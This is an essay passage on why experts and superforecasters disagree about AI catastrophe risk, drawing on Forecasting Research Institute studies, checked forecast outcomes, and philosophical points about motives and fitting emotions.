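If bias were only a matter of ignorance or haste, a long and careful discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. The concerned group were specialists whom the project's funder and other effective altruists had recommended. Over eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median answers:

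| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

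At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The two groups agreed almost exactly that machines would surpass people within the century, but their estimates of when people would become powerless differed by 405 years. The sceptics seem to have expected machines to think better than humans for centuries without taking charge, and the institute admits it does not fully understand why.

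The organisers considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. They found moderate evidence against lack of effort or misunderstanding as the cause, because both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. The answer to one of the best questions they found, which will be known by 2030, should narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Different expectations about the longer term, such as how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond, explained more.

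These disagreements came from different general views of the world. The sceptics assumed that things usually change slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader objected that this trust might not reflect temperament, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory.

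The institute also mentioned "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences unrelated to the evidence, and cited research on motivated reasoning, but it did not test for these factors. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This could reflect loyalty to their group, though it is also sensible to follow well-informed colleagues.

Other evidence suggests that the two sides want the same things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what current AI could do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can eventually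 settle such questions, but until it does, hopes and fears can easily influence forecasts that nothing will contradict for years.

### Who turned out to be right?

Some forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament for specialists and superforecasters, whom its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes as two groups with distinctive claims to knowledge of the future. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, and by September 2025 the answers to 38 of them were known.

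Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. An AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

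The specialists' forecasts of AI progress were too low, whereas fear would be expected to make them too high. Both specialists and superforecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Wishful thinking could explain why forecasts were too high for a technology that people want and too low for one that may worry them.

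However, a simpler explanation for the difference between the groups is that superforecasters assume the world changes slowly, whatever they feel about it. In both fields, they expected less change than the specialists did, which made them less wrong about carbon capture and more wrong about AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions with known answers. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far do not show whose long-term fears to trust more. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the existing trend.

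Superforecasters have since moved towards the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how a different panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. This is consistent with the 2023 project, in which sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. 70% of superforecasters still expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, so they had not necessarily become more afraid.

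### What a motive can and cannot show

In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis described a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. Someone who suspects him of wishful thinking can find out only by checking the sums. The man's wishes matter only if someone finds a mistake, which they may then explain. Similarly, an intellectual could hate the idea of a thinking machine and still have a good argument against it, and someone who enjoys apocalyptic stories could be right about an apocalypse.

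Experts' motives matter more to people who have to take their word, as most of the public does. If a scientist would call AI harmless whether or not it was, the statement isn't evidence either way. Calm and frightened experts may both have motives for their views, so a listener can't decide whom to believe by counting biases. It is more useful to ask what each expert predicted in advance, and whether their reasons persuade people with different interests.

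A feeling can also be a reasonable response to the facts instead of a source of error. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting if it represents its object accurately. Fear of a tiger is fitting and fear of a house spider in England is not, even if fearing the tiger makes someone freeze and fearing the spider does no harm.

By this standard, a mathematician who is sad that machines now prove the best theorems has a fitting emotion, because something they valued has gone. Feeling worthless would not be fitting, because losing to a machine does not make a person's life matter less. Fear of AI is fitting if the danger is real, and even a small probability can be enough when so much is at stake. A patient whose doctor mentions a 5% chance of a fatal illness is not irrational to feel afraid, although they might make better decisions once calm.

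Emotions can even help people face evidence they have been avoiding. Bengio's love for his grandson, for example, made him examine arguments about AI that he already knew.
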